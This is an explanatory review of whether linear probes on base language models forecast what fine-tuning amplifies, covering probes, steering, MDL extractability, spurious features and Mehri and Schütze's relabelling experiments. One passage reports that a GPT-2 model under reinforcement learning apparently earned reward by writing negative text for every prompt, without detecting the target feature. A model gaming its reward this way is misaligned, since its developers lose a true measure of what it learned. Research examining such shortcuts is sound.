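# Linear probes on a base model as a forecast of what fine-tuning amplifies

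## What a linear probe measures and what it is asked to predict

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to detect whether a concept is present in the input, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Probes take little compute to train and run, and researchers have mostly used them to describe a model as it stands. A more ambitious use is to forecast how fine-tuning will change a model. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base language model, which fine-tuning then adapts to a task or to the role of an assistant. The argument is that if a probe can read a concept in the base model, fine-tuning that depends on the concept will strengthen the existing representation rather than learn a new one. Developers could then learn something about the fine-tuned models by probing the base model before they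 train them.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which is the input to the next layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, the residual stream at each token is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so each activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A direction for a concept is a vector in that space along which inputs with the concept lie apart from inputs without it.

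It may seem surprising that a model would represent something as abstract as harmfulness along a straight line. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture forces this because the parts of a transformer read the residual stream through linear maps, so any feature they read this way must occupy the same subspace in every context. To test this, the researchers trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output layer in place of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, though the probe succeeded in some runs. Linear directions are common, but a linear probe can fail even when the activations contain the information.

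The probe itself is a single formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights and b is an offset. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and the sigmoid function converts w·h + b into a probability between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, the usual training method, adjusts w and b without changing the model's own weights. The score depends only on how far h lies along w. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that shifting h at right angles to w therefore leaves the score unchanged.

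A concept is decodable if the probe beats a stated baseline on inputs outside its training set, and that baseline should usually be stronger than chance. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave chat models contradictory instructions from the developer and the user. On the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow. But a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of wording reached 80%, so the activations account for a gain of 17 percentage points rather than the 47 by which the probe beats chance. Belinkov (2021) reviews other comparisons in *Probing Classifiers*, including randomly initialised models and control tasks with random labels.

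A direction can also be computed as a difference of means, which is the average activation over inputs with the concept minus the average over inputs without it, μ⁺ − μ⁻. It can differ from the w of a logistic regression, because the weights that classify best also depend on how the points scatter within each class. Suppose the class means differ by (2,0), but the points within each class scatter mostly along the diagonal (1,1). The weights that best separate the classes then lie close to (1,−1), about 45° from the difference of means. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) described a similar problem with logistic regression and found that difference-of-means probes classified about as well and had more influence on the model's output.

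The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. Rotation is the corresponding angle. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.7 indicates a strong resemblance, even though a rotation of 45° sounds large. The directions being compared must come from the same extraction method. Balp-Straffon and colleagues applied three methods to one model, and although all three separated the classes, the average pairwise cosines between their directions (ignoring sign) were only 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. The directions must also share a coordinate system. In one model family, Tsatsos found that unscaled cosines varied between 0.63 and 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out, because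 a few very large coordinates dominated the result. Dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations removed the problem.

Steering uses a direction to intervene on the model. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces h with h + c·v, where v is the direction and c the strength, and looks for a change in the output. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, scale v so that c = 1 moves the average activation without a behaviour exactly to the average with it, which makes different directions comparable. The direction that best detects a behaviour is often poor at steering it. In experiments by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the direction with the cleanest separation raised the share of coherent answers that followed the developer from 13% to only 16%, while an average of four separate probes raised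 it to 53%.

### How fine-tuning changes a base model

Supervised fine-tuning continues training a model on prompts paired with target answers, raising the probability of each token in the target. If a stronger model wrote the targets, this is a form of distillation. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers, or 0.4% as many.

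The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA can affect the outcome. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student model trained on the outputs of a steered model. Both methods moved the student's activations towards the steering direction, but full fine-tuning shifted its behaviour less than rank-8 LoRA did.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of target answers. The model writes an answer, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-2, a small model, continue film reviews and rewarded positive or negative sentiment depending on the prompt. A second model graded the sentiment. For mathematics and code, the reward often comes from an automatic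 check of the answer. Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model.

Fine-tuning changes some models much more than others. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, activations in distilled models had average cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of their base models on the same prompts. For checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone, the average was 0.9998 or higher, so those checkpoints changed too little to test a forecast of what fine-tuning amplifies.

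### The forecast

In its simplest form, the forecast is that if a linear probe can decode a concept from the base model, fine-tuning will amplify that concept rather than learn it from scratch. Amplifying a concept means widening the separation along its existing direction or increasing that direction's effect on the output.

A simple example shows why fine-tuning might amplify a difference already present in the base model. Suppose an output layer scores the concept as v·h, where h is the activation, v starts at zero, and the two classes are equally common. Every prediction begins at one half, and the first step of gradient descent moves v in proportion to μ⁺ − μ⁻, the difference between the two classes' mean activations. Once v points in that direction, gradient descent moves the activations of positive examples forward along v and those of negative examples back, which widens the existing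 gap. In real fine-tuning, all the layers may move at once and the output layer seldom starts at zero, so the argument only makes amplification plausible.

Variance, rather than decodability, may predict what fine-tuning amplifies. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026), an audit of models pretrained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, concludes that fine-tuning concentrates on whichever direction already carries the most variance, whether or not that direction matches the label. In those models, a high-variance direction distinguished one recorded person from another, and fine-tuning amplified it throughout. A direction can carry little variance and still be easy to decode. If the class means differ by only 0.1 but the points within each class scatter by only 0.01, a probe will separate the classes almost perfectly.

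### Use, generalization and the same direction

Researchers have attached the forecast to three different outcomes, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) forecasts which features a model will use after fine-tuning, meaning which features its output will depend on. It hypothesises that the more easily a feature can be extracted after pretraining, the less evidence the fine-tuning data must contain before the model relies on it. A probe cannot show that a model uses a feature because, as Belinkov stresses, the probe is trained separately and can succeed whether or not the model draws on the same information. Testing for use requires either an intervention, such as steering, or behavioural test cases in which the feature and a competing cue imply different answers.

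*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) forecasts generalization, measured as the fine-tuned model's accuracy on cases absent from its training. A stricter test draws those cases from a different source than the training data. Even high accuracy on that test does not show how the model reaches its answers, because another cue may accompany the concept in the new cases, as in training.

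Read most literally, "amplified" means that the same direction carries the concept before and after fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this claim in saying that post-training only tunes the "volume" of character traits. Testing the claim requires measuring the cosine between the two models' directions, and preferably also running the base model's probe on the fine-tuned model without retraining the probe, and steering the fine-tuned model with the base model's direction. Even a positive result is little evidence that both models use the direction in the same way. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports closely matching directions in a base model and a reasoning model fine-tuned from it, but steering with either direction changed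 the targeted behaviour only in the reasoning model.

A two-dimensional example shows how these measurements can disagree. Before training, the gap between the class means is (2,0), and the points within each class scatter evenly around their mean with a spread of 1. Training changes the gap but not the scatter or the midpoint between the classes.

| Gap after training | What happened | Cosine with old gap | Accuracy of old probe | Accuracy of new probe |
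|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | No change | 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| (6,0) | Amplification | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| (2,2) | Rotation by 45° | 0.71 | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| (0,3) | New direction | 0 | 50.0% | 93.3% |

A newly trained probe improves in every case where something changed, so a rise in probe accuracy after fine-tuning is not evidence of amplification. The old probe falls to chance only in the new-direction case, so it does identify that one. Its accuracy does not change under the rotation, because the gap along its axis is still 2. The word "rotation" also hides a problem for the forecast. The gap of (2,2) is the old gap, unchanged, plus a new component of (0,2), and all of the improvement comes from the new component.

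Amplification can also leave the gap unchanged. If later layers come to respond three times as strongly to the same (2,0), the concept's effect on the output grows, but every number in the table stays the same as before training. The change would be detectable only from the model's behaviour or by steering.

### Why accuracy ranks concepts poorly

Forecasting which concepts fine-tuning will amplify more readily requires a scale for comparing them, and probe accuracy is a bad one near 100%. For two equally common Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes with a gap δ between their means and a spread σ, the best achievable accuracy is Φ(δ/2σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Doubling δ/σ from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 69.1% to 84.1%, but doubling it from 4 to 8 raises accuracy only from 97.7% to about 99.997%. On a test set of 1,000 examples, a probe would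 make about 23 errors at 4 and almost always none at 8. It would also make none at 16, so its accuracy would not distinguish that concept from the one at 8.

Many studies report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. It needs no threshold, which is useful when different kinds of probe centre their scores in different places, as Bajwa and Poesio note. However, AUC saturates even sooner than accuracy. Tsatsos derives that, under the same Gaussian assumptions, AUC equals Φ(δ/(σ√2)), so increasing δ/σ from 4 to 8 raises it only from 0.998 to 1.000. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead propose description length, which also reflects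 the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy.

### What a fair test requires

The researcher has to fix the prediction before fine-tuning, including the layer and the type of probe. A researcher who starts from a direction in the fine-tuned model and looks for a counterpart in the base model will often find some resemblance, because there are dozens of layers and several extraction methods to choose from. That is a legitimate way to study where a behaviour came from, but it does not forecast what fine-tuning will amplify.

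The probe must also outperform simpler predictors. A concept may be easy both to decode and to fine-tune because it is frequent in pretraining text, in which case frequency would explain the result without the probe's score. Mehri and Schütze compare their probe with how well the pretrained model already recalls the facts, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples, and how often the subjects occur in a pretraining corpus. The rival explanation from the brain-recording models is a reason to add the variance along the direction to that list.

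Testing the forecast requires concepts that range from highly decodable to ones the probe decodes poorly, for which the forecast is failure or slow learning. If a researcher probes only one highly decodable concept and fine-tuning amplifies it, the result is equally consistent with fine-tuning that amplifies whatever the model is trained on, decodable or not. Mehri and Schütze use 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent, in each of eleven models. With that many, a researcher can check whether the order of the probe scores before training matches the order of the outcomes after it.

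## Choosing between two features that both fit the training data

A probe can recover semantic roles, such as who followed whom, with more than 90% accuracy from the activations of BERT, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words. Yet fine-tuning often leaves this information unused. In 2019 Thomas McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another. The fine-tuned model accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", because all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap were labeled "entailment". The overlap rule failed on the other 10%, where semantic roles would have helped.

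In an early direct test of the forecast, Lovering and colleagues asked why fine-tuning settles on the less reliable of two features when a model can learn both. They proposed that the outcome can be predicted from how easily the model can extract one feature compared with the other and how many training examples contradict the less reliable one.

### Target features, spurious features and evidence

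A target feature, t, determines the label exactly. A spurious feature, s, usually accompanies t in the training data but may not elsewhere. In one task, the model decides whether a sentence is grammatical. The target feature is whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is whether the noun just before the verb is singular. The two features divide all sentences into four groups.

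| Group | t | s | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | grammatical | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. |
| Neither | no | no | ungrammatical | The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. |
| Spurious-only | no | yes | ungrammatical | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
| Target-only | yes | no | grammatical | The piano teachers of the lawyers wound the handyman. |

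If the training set contains only the "both" and "neither" groups, t and s predict every label equally well. Spurious-only examples make t the better predictor, because s is present but the label is negative. The spurious-only rate is the share of these examples in the training set. Target-only examples would also make t the better predictor, but Lovering and colleagues left them out of training, arguing that real datasets always contain some shortcuts of this kind.

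After fine-tuning, the error rate on new spurious-only examples measures how much the model's behaviour still depends on s. This may not match how easily a probe can decode s. For example, debiasing a model sometimes makes the bias easier to decode.

### Extractability measured in bits

Probe accuracy didn't help compare the features, because the pretrained language models could learn both features almost perfectly in 18 of the 20 English-language pairs. Lovering and colleagues instead used the prequential, or online, form of minimum description length (MDL). Voita and Titov explain the method with an example in which Alice and Bob both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

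They first agree on a classifier, its random seeds and its training algorithm. Alice sends the first block of labels without the classifier's help, at one bit per yes-or-no label. Both of them then train the classifier on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a coin flip costs one bit, while a label given a probability of only 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. For K possible labels the total is

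L = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where n₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next.

This invented example has 32 yes-or-no labels and two features, one easy to learn and one hard. The classifier gives every correct label within a block the same probability, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

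| Labels sent | Labels trained on | Easy: probability | Easy: cost in bits | Hard: probability | Hard: cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 | none | 4.00 | none | 4.00 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 5.90 |
| 17–32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 2.43 |
| Total | | | 6.11 | | 16.33 |

After training on all 32 labels, the two classifiers might have the same near-perfect accuracy, but their description lengths still differ by a factor of 2.7 because the hard feature took more examples to learn. If the easy feature is spurious and the hard one is the target, their relative extractability, MDL(s)/MDL(t), is 6.11/16.33, or 0.37. A ratio above 1 means the target is the easier feature.

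The variational code, another standard way to compute description length, adds a penalty for the complexity of the classifier's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which uses the prequential code instead, cites earlier work in which the variational code gave looser bounds and tracked generalization less closely.

The most important caveat for the forecast is that Lovering and colleagues measured these description lengths by fine-tuning all of the model's weights, not by training linear probes. Each measurement amounts to a series of full fine-tuning runs on one feature in isolation. The experiments therefore test whether the ease of learning each feature separately predicts which one the model will use when both fit the data. A linear probe on the frozen model might rank the features in the same order, but it might also miss information that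 fine-tuning can quickly bring out.

### Sequences of numbers

Lovering and colleagues began with an artificial task, in which a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. The target feature varied, and with it the difficulty of the task:

| Target feature | MDL(t), in thousands of bits | MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|
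| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| It begins with a duplicate | 176 | 0.002 |
| It contains adjacent duplicates | 242 | 0.001 |
| Its first and last numbers match | 398 | 0.001 |

The training set had 200,000 examples, half "both" and half "neither". The experimenters then replaced between 0% and 50% of them with spurious-only examples. When the target was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples, or about 200, were spurious-only. It kept making errors when the target was a match between the first and last numbers, even when a large share of the training data contradicted the spurious feature.

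The result fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is limited. Three of the four ratios are nearly identical, so the experiment in effect compares one easy target with three hard ones. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that a wider range of features would help. The longest description lengths are also hard to interpret. Sending 200,000 labels without a classifier would take 200,000 bits, yet two of the features took more than that, because the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks and then gave wrong labels high probability. The network also had no pretraining, so the task shows how ease of learning trades off against evidence, but not what pretraining contributes.

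### Twenty sets of English sentences

The main experiment used pretrained models and sentences generated from simple grammars. Seven of the twenty datasets are about subject-verb agreement. Four are about negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that are grammatical only in certain contexts, as in "no girl ever played" but not "a girl ever played". The other nine are about filler-gap dependencies, as in "I know what you recognized", where "what" stands in for the missing object. The spurious features include sentence length, verb tense, particular words and whether nouns are singular.

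Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, its successor RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2. For comparison, they also trained a recurrent network on GloVe vectors, an older pretrained representation that gives each word one fixed vector. The training sets started from 2,000 sentences, so a spurious-only rate of 0.001 meant about two spurious-only sentences. They measured each model's F-score, which combines precision and recall, and averaged it over all spurious-only rates and test groups. A model gets a high average if it adopts the target feature after seeing few spurious-only sentences.

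The table gives Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. A long description length means a feature is hard to extract, so the hypothesis predicts a negative correlation for MDL(t) and positive correlations in the other columns.

| Model | MDL(t) | MDL(s) | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | MDL(s) − MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
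| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| GloVe network | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The ratio and the difference both predicted the outcome for all four transformers. None of the correlations was significant for the GloVe network, which learned only 11 of the 20 tasks and usually needed a spurious-only rate of 0.5 to do so. When the target was easier to extract than its competitor, the transformers classified sentences correctly even at a spurious-only rate of zero, where the training data did not favor the target. Probe accuracy did not predict the outcome.

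The simplest version of the forecast uses only the concept of interest, which corresponds to the MDL(t) column. The correlation in that column is weak and not significant for RoBERTa, but for T5 it is the strongest in the row. The choice of datasets may partly explain this difference. Without two filler-gap datasets on which BERT barely learned the spurious feature, BERT's MDL(t) ranges from 93 to 443 bits and its MDL(s) from 12 to 319. The spurious features therefore differ proportionally far more in difficulty than the targets do, and a measure that leaves them out misses most of the variation. For T5 the two ranges are about equally wide, but it is still unclear why its MDL(s) predicts nothing.

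The comparison between absolute and relative extractability is also sensitive to which feature pairs are included. The published analysis includes only pairs for which the model could learn each feature to at least 90% accuracy, which removed two of the twenty pairs for the transformers. With those two restored, T5's correlation weakens from −0.91 to −0.57 for MDL(t) and rises from 0.57 to 0.67 for the ratio, so the ratio becomes the better predictor.

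The choice of outcome also matters. In an earlier version of the paper, Lovering and colleagues used the evidence a model needed, meaning the lowest spurious-only rate at which its F-score passed 0.99. The ratio's correlation with this outcome was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, while MDL(t) alone had correlations of only 0.44 and 0.48. For the same outcome, the published version reports −0.79 and −0.55 for the ratio, but 0.68 and 0.81 for MDL(t). For GPT-2, the ratio's correlation is only −0.29 and not significant. The general link between extractability and use holds across these changes, but relative extractability is the better predictor only for some models.

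Even the general link is less surprising than it looks. Target-only sentences are hard to construct in English, because "ever" needs a trigger such as "no", and a model can memorise the triggers. The experimenters therefore estimated MDL(t) by training a classifier to separate "both" sentences from spurious-only ones. A model has to learn the same distinction during the main fine-tuning in order to reject s, so if it learns slowly in one setting, it will probably learn slowly in the other.

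For the same reason, the English test sets contain no target-only sentences. A model that called a sentence grammatical only when t and s were both present would score perfectly on the other three groups. Low error on spurious-only sentences therefore shows that the output depends on t, but not that the model has stopped using s. In the number task, which did include target-only tests, every network eventually learned to classify the "both" examples, but some still failed on target-only examples.

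Lovering and colleagues also state that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, to make a feature more extractable, and then checking whether the model relies on it more after fine-tuning. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) comes closer to a causal test by varying the pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned models to count a particular token, using data in which a spurious cue also pointed to the answer. When the token had been rare in the pretraining task, the fine-tuned model did well only if the cue was present. When the token had been more common, the model could do well without the cue, provided the cue had not matched the answer perfectly during fine-tuning. This shows that pretraining can change which feature a fine-tuned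 model uses, although the researchers varied how often the token appeared rather than directly varying its extractability.

### The same choice under reinforcement learning

Cruz and colleagues repeated the test with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model. In the film-review task for GPT-2, the target feature determined which sentiment earned the reward. If the model relied on the spurious feature instead, it would write positive text for prompts that contained only the spurious feature and lose reward.

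They measured extractability with Lovering and colleagues' method, averaging over five runs. The last column below gives the lowest spurious-only rate at which the model earned a high reward on spurious-only prompts.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening dash | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 0.05 |
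| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dollar sign | Hash sign, placed first if both appear | 1.33 | 0 |
| Dollar sign | Hash sign, placed second if both appear | 1.58 | 0 |
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | 0 |

The order is what the hypothesis predicts. With 24,576 training prompts, a rate of 0.01 is about 250 contrary examples and a rate of 0.5 is about 12,300. Reward also rose with relative extractability when GPT-2 had to avoid toxic text, and in a larger version of GPT-2. Because of hardware limits, though, Cruz and colleagues had to reuse the smaller model's description lengths for the larger one.

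However, the figure of 0.5 for the hardest task is misleading. At high spurious-only rates, reward on "both" prompts fell sharply. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. That policy earns full reward on spurious-only prompts without detecting the target feature. This row therefore probably does not show that the model learned to use a hard feature once it had enough evidence.

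Cruz and colleagues also discarded every run in which the model failed to earn a high reward on "neither" prompts, because they took this as a sign that training had not converged. They argue that developers would likewise keep only models that had improved. But this limits the results to successful runs, which a forecaster could not identify before training. The filter would also keep a model that always writes negative text, since negative text is the right answer to a "neither" prompt.

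Unlike the English experiments of Lovering and colleagues, these also tested target-only prompts, with mixed results. In the rating task, reward on target-only prompts rose as the spurious-only rate increased. With the opening dash as the target, the model earned a high reward even when that rate was zero. In most of the other tasks, raising the rate did not reliably teach the model to respond to the target alone. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of prompt it saw in training, and no general rule it could apply to target-only prompts.

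They also trained a small transformer on strings of digits and rewarded it for writing an increasing or decreasing sequence, depending on the target feature. At a spurious-only rate of 0.1, the model earned more than 90% of the maximum reward when the target was the presence of a 1, which was about as extractable as the spurious feature. When the target was a match between the first and last digits, which had a ratio of 0.29, the model never earned a high reward at that rate on either spurious-only or target-only prompts.

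### How pretraining changes the preference

If extractability governs the choice, a model's preferences should shift as pretraining makes some features easier to extract. To examine how preferences depend on the amount of pretraining, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

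Each of the 20 ambiguous tasks paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". Each test sentence had only one of the two features. The test sentences also came from different templates, so a model could not succeed by recognising the training sentences. The score was the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature, from 1 for a consistent linguistic rule to −1 for a consistent surface rule.

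Before the ambiguous tasks, Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned each model on every feature separately to check that it could learn them. Most models did so almost perfectly, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two syntactic features. Yet when a surface feature and a linguistic feature both fitted the training data, all twelve smaller-scale models showed an overall preference for surface rules. Only the public model consistently showed a linguistic preference, and even it adopted the surface rule much of the time.

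Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that contradicted the surface rule. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to linguistic rules somewhere between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. The models pretrained on 1 million words never completed the switch. In a task that set irregular past-tense verbs against capitalisation, the public model needed only 10 contradicting sentences out of 10,000 to switch.

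These results count against forecasts based only on whether a concept is decodable. Models could learn most of the linguistic features after relatively little pretraining but began to use them over competing features only after far more. Relative extractability could explain the gap, because a feature might keep getting easier to learn relative to its competitors long after accuracy had reached its ceiling. Warstadt and colleagues did not measure description length, so their results do not test that explanation. The public model is also an imperfect comparison because it was trained on a wider mixture of text as well as more text.

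A comparison of BERT and RoBERTa shows why a forecast should take account of the spurious feature as well as the target. In one of Lovering and colleagues' agreement datasets, where the spurious feature is sentence length, the ratio of MDL(s) to MDL(t) is almost the same for the two models, at 0.51 for BERT and 0.47 for RoBERTa. Both features have a much lower MDL in RoBERTa. MDL(t) is 17 bits, compared with 183 for BERT, and MDL(s) is 8 bits, compared with 94. MDL(t) alone would suggest that RoBERTa should adopt the target much more quickly than BERT.

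The type of surface feature also mattered. The models studied by Warstadt and colleagues seldom relied on sentence length, even when the training data contained no evidence against it, but they strongly preferred rules based on capitalisation. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) offers a theoretical account of why pretraining a model to predict missing words can make it less dependent on spurious features tied to particular words, but this would not explain a preference for capitalisation.

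### Larger models and choices made from a prompt

The fine-tuned models in these experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and are small by current standards, so the strength of the correlations may differ in current models. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested a similar choice in two versions of the much larger GPT-3, without fine-tuning the models themselves. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. They then tested the models on 1,200 examples in which the features predicted different labels.

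Both versions usually labelled reviews by sentiment rather than by length, punctuation or the presence of a word such as "food". When judging entailment or answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, the original model tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while the instruction-tuned version (fine-tuned to follow requests) followed the meaning of the text. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the model to similar tasks, but the two versions also differed in their pretraining data.

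This experiment shows that a preference can persist in a larger model despite evidence against it. Averaged across tasks, the instruction-tuned model followed the alternative feature on 30.5% of test examples. Adding prompt examples that supported only that feature raised the figure to 51.6%, and adding an explanation of the intended rule after each example raised it to 64.3%. The experiment cannot test the forecast, because Si and colleagues did not measure extractability or change any weights.

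## Teaching new facts built on relations the model already encodes

Lovering and colleagues could predict which of two features a model would use, but only after fine-tuning it on each feature separately. Mehri and Schütze use a linear probe on frozen activations, before any fine-tuning, to predict generalization to new subjects.

Mehri and Schütze call a fact active if a model can generalize from it beyond recalling it, and inert if the model can recall it but cannot generalize from it in a given task. They propose that the more easily a linear probe can read a relation's answers before fine-tuning, the more active that relation's facts will be.

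### Relabelling Europe as "crab"

Mehri and Schütze start from a relation the model already encodes, such as the one between a place and its continent. They replace each continent with a randomly drawn animal, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia, so Paris and Munich map to "crab" and Tokyo maps to "zebra". They fine-tune all of the model's weights on some of the places without mentioning continents or the relabelling rule. Then they test whether the model answers "crab" for Munich, which they left out of fine-tuning.

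The training sentences describe a fictional book in which every entry has an animal emblem. One of them ends "The emblem of Italy shows the crab", which adds a fact about a story and does not contradict anything the model has learned about Italy. Each place appears in four wordings, and the test uses a fifth. Training repeats every fact 80 times, and every model reached an accuracy of 1.00 on its training places. A failure to learn the training facts therefore does not explain poor results on the test places.

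Without the relabelling, the test would measure little more than recall, because a model can answer "Europe" for Munich from pretraining alone. No pretraining text pairs Munich with a crab in this fictional book, so the model has to use something that Munich shares with Paris and the other European places. Drawing the labels at random keeps the model from succeeding by association, as it might if an experimenter chose them by hand and assigned the kangaroo to Australia. Mehri and Schütze also exclude animal names close in meaning to any of the relation's subjects or answers.

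The relabelling does not affect a linear probe, however, because it changes only the names of the classes. A classifier that sorts places by continent sorts them equally well into "crab" and "zebra". The experiment therefore compares a linear classifier, which has to use the activations as they are, with a full network, which can change them, on effectively the same task.

### Pre-linearity, Recall and Generalization

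Pre-linearity is the probe's score on the original relation. For the prompt "Paris is located in", the probe takes the activation h at "Paris" and reduces it to 16 numbers:

z_k = v_k·(h − μ)/σ_k, for k = 1, …, 16

Here μ is the average activation over the places used to fit the probe. The vectors v₁ to v₁₆ are the principal components, the 16 directions along which those activations vary most, and σ_k is the standard deviation along v_k. Dividing by σ_k, called whitening, gives all 16 numbers the same variance. The probe then computes a probability for each continent as softmax(Wz + b), where softmax extends the sigmoid to more than two classes.

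Mehri and Schütze use cross-validation so that they never test the probe on a place it was fitted on. They set aside 10 of the 100 training places, fit the probe on the other 90, and repeat this until they have tested every place once. Choosing the layer that scores best on the 10 test places would inflate the result, so they choose it using only the 90, fitting on 72 places and testing on the other 18, five times over. None of these steps uses the places reserved for testing the fine-tuned model.

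The score averages the probe's accuracy on each answer, so a continent with many places counts no more than one with few. Mehri and Schütze subtract the score of a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. That baseline scores close to one divided by the number of answers, so with five answers, a probe that averages 80% has a Pre-linearity of about 0.60.

Recall is the original model's accuracy on the original relation. For example, the model is right about Paris if, after "Paris is located in", it gives "Europe" a higher probability than any other continent. Generalization is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the reserved places, where it is right if it gives the correct animal a higher probability than any of the relation's other animals. The reserved places come from the same list as the training places, so they are new subjects but not out of distribution.

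### Results across 70 relations

Of the 70 relations, 53 come from BEAR-big, a collection built to test factual knowledge, and 11 come from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023). Mehri and Schütze made the other six, which are about towns, such as a town's region or population band. The eleven models have between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. Some are base models and others had already been post-trained, so "before fine-tuning" does not always mean straight after pretraining. This seems to make little difference. For Qwen3.5-9B, the one model tested in both forms, the correlation between Pre-linearity and Generalization was 0.87 in the base version and 0.90 in the post-trained one.

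The table gives the lowest and highest correlation with Generalization among the eleven models, each calculated across the 70 relations.

| Predictor | Controlling for | Correlation with Generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-linearity | nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Pre-linearity | Recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Pre-linearity | number of answers | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Pre-linearity | number of training subjects | 0.82 to 0.89 |
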